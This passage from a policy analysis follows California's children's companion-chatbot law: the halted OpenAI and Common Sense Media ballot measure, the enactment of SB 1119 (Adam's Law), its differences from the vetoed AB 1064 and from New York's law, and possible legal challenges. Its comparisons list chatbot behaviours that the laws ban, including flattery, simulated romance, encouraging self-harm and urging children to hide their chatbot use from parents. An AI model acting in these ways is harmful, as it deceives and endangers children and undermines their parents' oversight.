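The mistake matters because Padilla, SB 243's author, objected that putting the rules in the constitution would make them unnecessarily hard to update. His objection is weaker against a statute that the legislature could amend with a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature. Both houses had passed AB 1064 by more than two-thirds, so a popular child-safety bill could plausibly have reached that threshold again.

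A second condition, that amendments be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure", might have caused more trouble because those purposes included enforcement by the attorney general. If the legislature had later allowed private lawsuits, a company could have argued in court that this changed the system voters had chosen instead of furthering it. Padilla's other objection, that public hearings would let more people comment on the rules, did not depend on whether the measure was constitutional.

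### Former allies object

Common Sense Media negotiated the agreement without the groups that had worked with it on AB 1064. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told reporters this was the first thing that alarmed him. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said advocates usually start with a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense Media had compromised before the bargaining began. Bennett suspected OpenAI wanted the two-thirds rule because it would make later restrictions harder to pass.

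On 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) set out their objections in a letter to the chairs of four legislative committees, including Bauer-Kahan. One of the eight signatories, Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California, had campaigned for AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media.

The critics mainly objected that the measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies would have had to assess and reduce only the risks of such injury, so a chatbot that left a child severely depressed but physically unhurt might not have counted. This gap was real, but the critics overstated it when they wrote that the protections applied only to severe harms, because separate clauses covered disordered eating, sexual content and emotional dependence.

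The signatories' concerns about enforcement were well founded. The measure capped most penalties at $1,000 per violation, compared with $25,000 in AB 1064, and offered no punitive damages. It also barred plaintiffs from suing under California's unfair competition law over a breach of the new duties. The signatories also feared that the measure would have blocked class actions under other laws, but this was less clear. The relevant clause preserved individual lawsuits for actual harm but neither preserved nor expressly banned class actions.

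Other objections in the letter were weaker:

- The signatories thought OpenAI would escape the limits on selling children's data because it was a non-profit. CalMatters had already reported that California and Delaware had agreed to let the company restructure as a public benefit corporation.
- They wrote that companies would have to alert parents only if a child "will" suffer harm. The text required an alert when there was "a material risk" that the child would, though it also let companies withhold the alert if it was not in the child's interest.
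- They objected that the public couldn't see the audits. The full reports were indeed confidential, but the measure also called for published high-level summaries, without making clear whether these would name companies.

Steyer defended the agreement as practical. He said that competing initiatives would confuse voters and that he would use whatever combination of legislation and ballot measures got protections into law. Lehane said that AI helps people solve hard problems and that parents should control how their children use it. When reporters asked about the February letter, Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law, but did not address the letter's specific objections. That claim was hard to reconcile with the October initiative, which had tougher prohibitions and larger penalties.

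### The halt

The sponsors stopped within days of the letter. The state cleared the initiative for signature gathering on 10 February, and by 12 February Fairplay (2026) and Encode had welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. Both groups had supported AB 1064. They said a broad coalition had been ready to fight the initiative, and they promised to oppose any bill that copied it.

That opposition probably influenced the decision. Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February, before the sponsors put the measure on hold. A campaign against well-known child-safety organisations would also have undermined the credibility OpenAI hoped to gain from the partnership. But Steyer had always treated legislation as an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) quotes him saying in January that, ideally, lawmakers would pass similar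 rules quickly and "save us a lot of money".

Timing also made the ballot less attractive. The state had suggested submitting signatures by 17 April if they were to be checked by random sample. From 10 February, the sponsors had 66 days to meet that date and would have needed more than 8,000 valid signatures a day. Stopping then let them avoid most of the expense of gathering signatures while Padilla and Bauer-Kahan worked on legislation.

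The sponsors took their proposals to the legislature, where 2026 bills built on the joint measure. OpenAI (2026) eventually supported one of them, SB 1119. Distrust persisted, partly because OpenAI funded a new group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a San Francisco Standard report that some people involved in the coalition had not known where its money came from.

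The initiative remained pending because the February decision had not formally withdrawn it. On 18 March, child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". According to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, the groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative fully, arguing that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them.

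By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described the effort as "halted" in one passage and "on hold" in another, and recorded no formal withdrawal. Either way, the initiative could no longer appear on that year's ballot, because the 25 June deadline for qualifying had passed.

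## How much of AB 1064 became law in 2026?

Adam's Law covers most of the harmful behaviour that AB 1064 listed and adds some more, such as simulating romantic interest in a child. But it replaces AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" test with a looser one, under which operators may offer a companion chatbot to children if they take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour.

### From two bills to one

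Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and by March 2026 the legislature had two. Padilla carried SB 1119 in the Senate, and Buffy Wicks carried a matching bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly with Bauer-Kahan. Both built on the framework of the halted ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

Neither bill had an outside sponsor. Common Sense Media supported both, as did the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, whose director had attacked the ballot measure a few months earlier. The Assembly's privacy committee passed AB 2023 by 13 to 2. No one voted against SB 1119 in the three committee votes recorded in the Senate's floor analysis, and the full Senate passed it 39 to 0.

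For a time each house was considering the other's bill, but only SB 1119 became law. *A Victory for Children*, the California Senate's press release on the bill's final passage, credits it to all three legislators. The Assembly passed the final text 64 to 4, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 31 August, again by 39 to 0. Newsom signed it on 10 September, one of more than a dozen bills on children's online safety that he signed that day, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

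### Which chatbots and users the law covers

The enacted text is Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026, which the legislative tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in full. It borrows SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that a system need not be designed for companionship to qualify, so the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, chatbots that colleges offer only for educational use, and chatbots that employers offer only to their staff.

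Switching off memory for minors would have taken a chatbot outside AB 1064, but it probably doesn't take one outside Adam's Law. That law requires operators to switch off memory for most children, so exempting chatbots for doing so would make little sense. A court would more likely look at what the system can do than at how one account is set up. The 16-year-old who asks her homework assistant about losing weight would then keep the law's other protections.

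Operators must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the main method is a signal from the phone's or computer's operating system that places the user in one of four age brackets under an earlier California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. When there is no signal, as is often the case in a web browser, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, the standard also used in AB 1064 and the state's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's draft regulations for the social media law accept facial analysis, government identification and some cryptographic checks, but not a user's own statement of age.

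An operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Nearly all the other duties apply to operators that let children in. Adam's Law therefore still gives companies some reason to exclude minors, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would, although a company can now meet the rules for admitting them.

### What operators must do for children

From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for these harms, take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds, and publish a child safety policy.

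An operator must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services. If it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It can therefore choose the crisis line without telling a parent. It is required to notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

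Several default settings can be changed only by a parent:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. Parents can also block all access for a child under 16. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen a stored conversation as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The text also appears to allow memory by default for them if the operator has effective controls to keep memory from weakening the safeguards, for instance by bringing up risky topics from earlier conversations.

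The law bars operators from selling children's personal information and from using what a child reveals in conversation to target advertisements. But an operator may show an advertisement based on an interest in a product that the child expressed during the same session. The law still goes further than the joint ballot measure, whose advertising ban probably didn't cover what children reveal in conversation.

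### The new safety test

Under Adam's Law, a harmful answer does not by itself prove a violation. If an assistant encouraged disordered eating in one of every million conversations, a court would ask how the operator had trained and tested the model to prevent such failures, whether the operator monitored long conversations, and how it responded when it learned of failures.

This removes the main reason to think that no general-purpose chatbot could comply. It also makes a family's case harder to prove. The parents of a girl whom a chatbot had encouraged to starve herself would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The risk assessments and records that the law requires could help the parents if they obtained them during a lawsuit.

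| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Adam's Law (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test | "Not foreseeably capable" of listed behaviour | "Reasonable measures" to prevent listed behaviour |
| Definition | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and sustained personal dialogue, all together | Capable of meeting social needs, including by sustaining a relationship |
| Self-harm, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating | No encouragement | No encouragement |
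| Violence and crime | No encouragement of violence, harm to others or illegal acts | No encouragement of physical or severe emotional harm to others; no general rule on crime |
| Mental health | No therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision | No diagnosis or treatment, mental or physical, except by federally regulated medical devices |
| Seeking help | No discouragement | No discouragement |
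| Sexual content | No erotic or sexually explicit interactions | No obscene matter or sexual abuse material |
| Sycophancy | No putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Engagement | No optimising engagement at the expense of guardrails | No discouraging breaks; time limits and no push notifications by default |
| Romance and reliance | No specific rule | No simulated romantic interest, claims of a special bond or encouragement of emotional reliance |
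| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Lawsuits by harmed children | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with a minimum level of harm |

Adam's Law also covers chatbots that claim to be human or to have emotions, ask for gifts to keep a relationship going, or encourage a child to hide their chatbot use from parents. AB 1064 had no specific rules on these behaviors.

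Two of the surviving prohibitions are narrower than before. One now covers obscenity, a narrower legal category than sexually explicit content, so some erotic writing might be allowed, although the rule on simulated romance would still prohibit part of it. The sycophancy rule now covers praise and flattery out of proportion to the context, so a chatbot that calmly agreed with a boy's delusion without complimenting him might not break it. But the new wording also resolves the industry's question about Santa Claus, because a chatbot can tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real without flattering the child.

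The penalties have changed, but it is hard to say whether they are tougher overall. Adam's Law calculates them per affected child, a point AB 1064 left open, so a negligent violation affecting a million children could in theory bring a $5 billion penalty. Local prosecutors can bring cases, as can the attorney general. Private lawsuits are more limited. A family can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, required notices and safeguards, or prohibited behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or misuse of the child's data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 to qualify, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

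### What changed after June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the text of 25 June for a hearing on 1 July. Its staff described the bill then as requiring "measures that prevent" the prohibited behaviour, without the word "reasonable". Legislators made many other changes over the following two months:

| | June text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Parental notice | Within 12 hours if a linked account shows a substantial risk of harm | Only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and the operator may provide a crisis line instead |
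| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Removed |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified release |
| Audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules | Every two years, with the first generally due by 1 January 2029 |
| Smaller operators | No revenue exemption from audits in the committee's summary | No audits before 2032 if revenue was under $500 million the previous year |
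| Memory | Deletion of conversations within 48 hours by default | No use of old conversations in new ones by default |
| Push notifications | Off at certain hours | Off at all hours by default |

Most of these changes favoured operators, but the notification rule became stricter, and the bans on romance, special bonds and emotional reliance were new. Committee staff had suggested that Padilla consider a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship.

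The version history kept by CalMatters (2026) also includes a broader draft, later than the June text, with a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. The final law doesn't contain this duty, which could have covered harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to list.

### Industry's objections and the case for a stronger bill

Industry opposition was milder than in 2025. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of trade groups, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The coalition objected to annual risk assessments, to audits on terms set by the attorney general, and to punitive damages that prosecutors could seek without proving harm. It also found the June definition of "excessively sycophantic"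 too subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The final law at least partly addressed each of these objections.

Legislators rejected some of the objections. The coalition had argued that nobody could apply a test of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", since children differ so much in age and resilience, but the phrase stayed in the law. TechNet objected that the time limits would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general productivity assistant for school. That is a fair criticism of the final law, especially for pupils who cannot get the two-hour limit lifted because their parents never link an account. The American Innovators Network argued that audits and risk assessments would burden start-ups most. The exemption until 2032 addresses the complaint about audits, but it probably also excuses many of the smaller apps built for companionship. OpenAI, Google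 and Meta are far too large to benefit from it.

OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters in July, but it eventually backed SB 1119. It had already accepted much of the same structure in the ballot measure. The law was tougher than that measure in some respects, since it let children sue over the new duties and set higher penalties.

Other groups thought the bill was too weak. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law still allows a chatbot to behave like a friend if it does not claim a special bond or encourage emotional reliance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for bans on training with children's conversations and on unpredictable rewards that keep children engaged. The law does not explicitly include either ban, though its limits on the use of personal information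 may restrict some training. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too but, like industry, recommended audits every two years instead of annually.

The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective offered support only if California borrowed from a bill that had just passed in New York.

### AB 1064's language in New York

New York's S. 9051 built on the language of AB 1064, according to the California committee's staff. For example, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* includes among its unsafe features outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of a chatbot's safety guardrails. This was the sixth behaviour AB 1064 prohibited, and Adam's Law has no direct equivalent.

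Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen kinds of unsafe feature in companion chatbots' interactions with children, including suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement of secrecy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue violators, and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) adds that providers must verify ages by more than one method, at least one of which cannot depend on government identification.

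Seven weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law, James Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in ...". He has a point if we compare only the two laws' prohibitions. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's prohibitions are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it hard to distinguish prohibited behaviour from ordinary responsiveness. Industry groups had made a similar complaint about AB 1064.

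### A six-month gap in California

When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it removes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, such as the break reminders and the limits on sexual content. The duties that replace them do not begin until 1 July, so for six months neither set of rules will apply to operators that check ages. The duty to check ages starts in January.

A prosecutor could argue that operators that treat everyone as a child owe the new protections from January, because the clause that gives them this option has no delayed starting date. The argument is uncertain, however, because the sections that contain the protections are not yet in force then.

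The gap is probably an accident. TechNet had complained that SB 1119 duplicated SB 243 with slightly different standards, and legislators responded by repealing the older rules without matching the dates. The gap may have little practical effect. SB 243's crisis protocol and its general rule on disclosing AI remain in force for all users, and companies that already have safeguards for minors have little reason to remove them for half a year, particularly with New York's law starting on the same day.

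### Who will audit the chatbots

The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that regulates AI auditors generally. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. The second version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law signed in September.

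That shorter version omits the first version's requirements that auditors be financially independent of the companies they audit and that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. They were evidently dropped because AB 1405 was to govern auditors instead. But AB 1405 does not bar unregistered auditors until 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Existing chatbots need their first audits by the same date, so an operator could have its first audit done in 2028 by an unregistered auditor.

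Under both versions, the attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report for cause. The public gets only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The final law omits a provision in the June text that would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data.

### Legal challenges

No court challenge to Adam's Law is known as of early December 2026. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over a different California law, which bans addictive social media features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*).

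If a company sues over Adam's Law, it will probably rely on the First Amendment. The American Innovators Network had already argued that the ban on excessive sycophancy in the June version might violate that amendment. The final law's rule on flattery looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than its rule on obscene matter, because flattery is ordinarily lawful speech, while obscenity has no constitutional protection.

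The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff argued that the state may restrict AI that is "operating on its own", since a model's output is not necessarily any person's expression. They cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology separates the output from human choices. They also cited the Garcia case, in which a federal judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence in May 2025 and let the suit proceed. Neither resolves the question, because Barrett wrote only for herself and the Garcia case settled before any appeal court could rule. A company could also reply that it chose its chatbot's personality deliberately, which would make the chatbot's flattery closer to the company's own speech.
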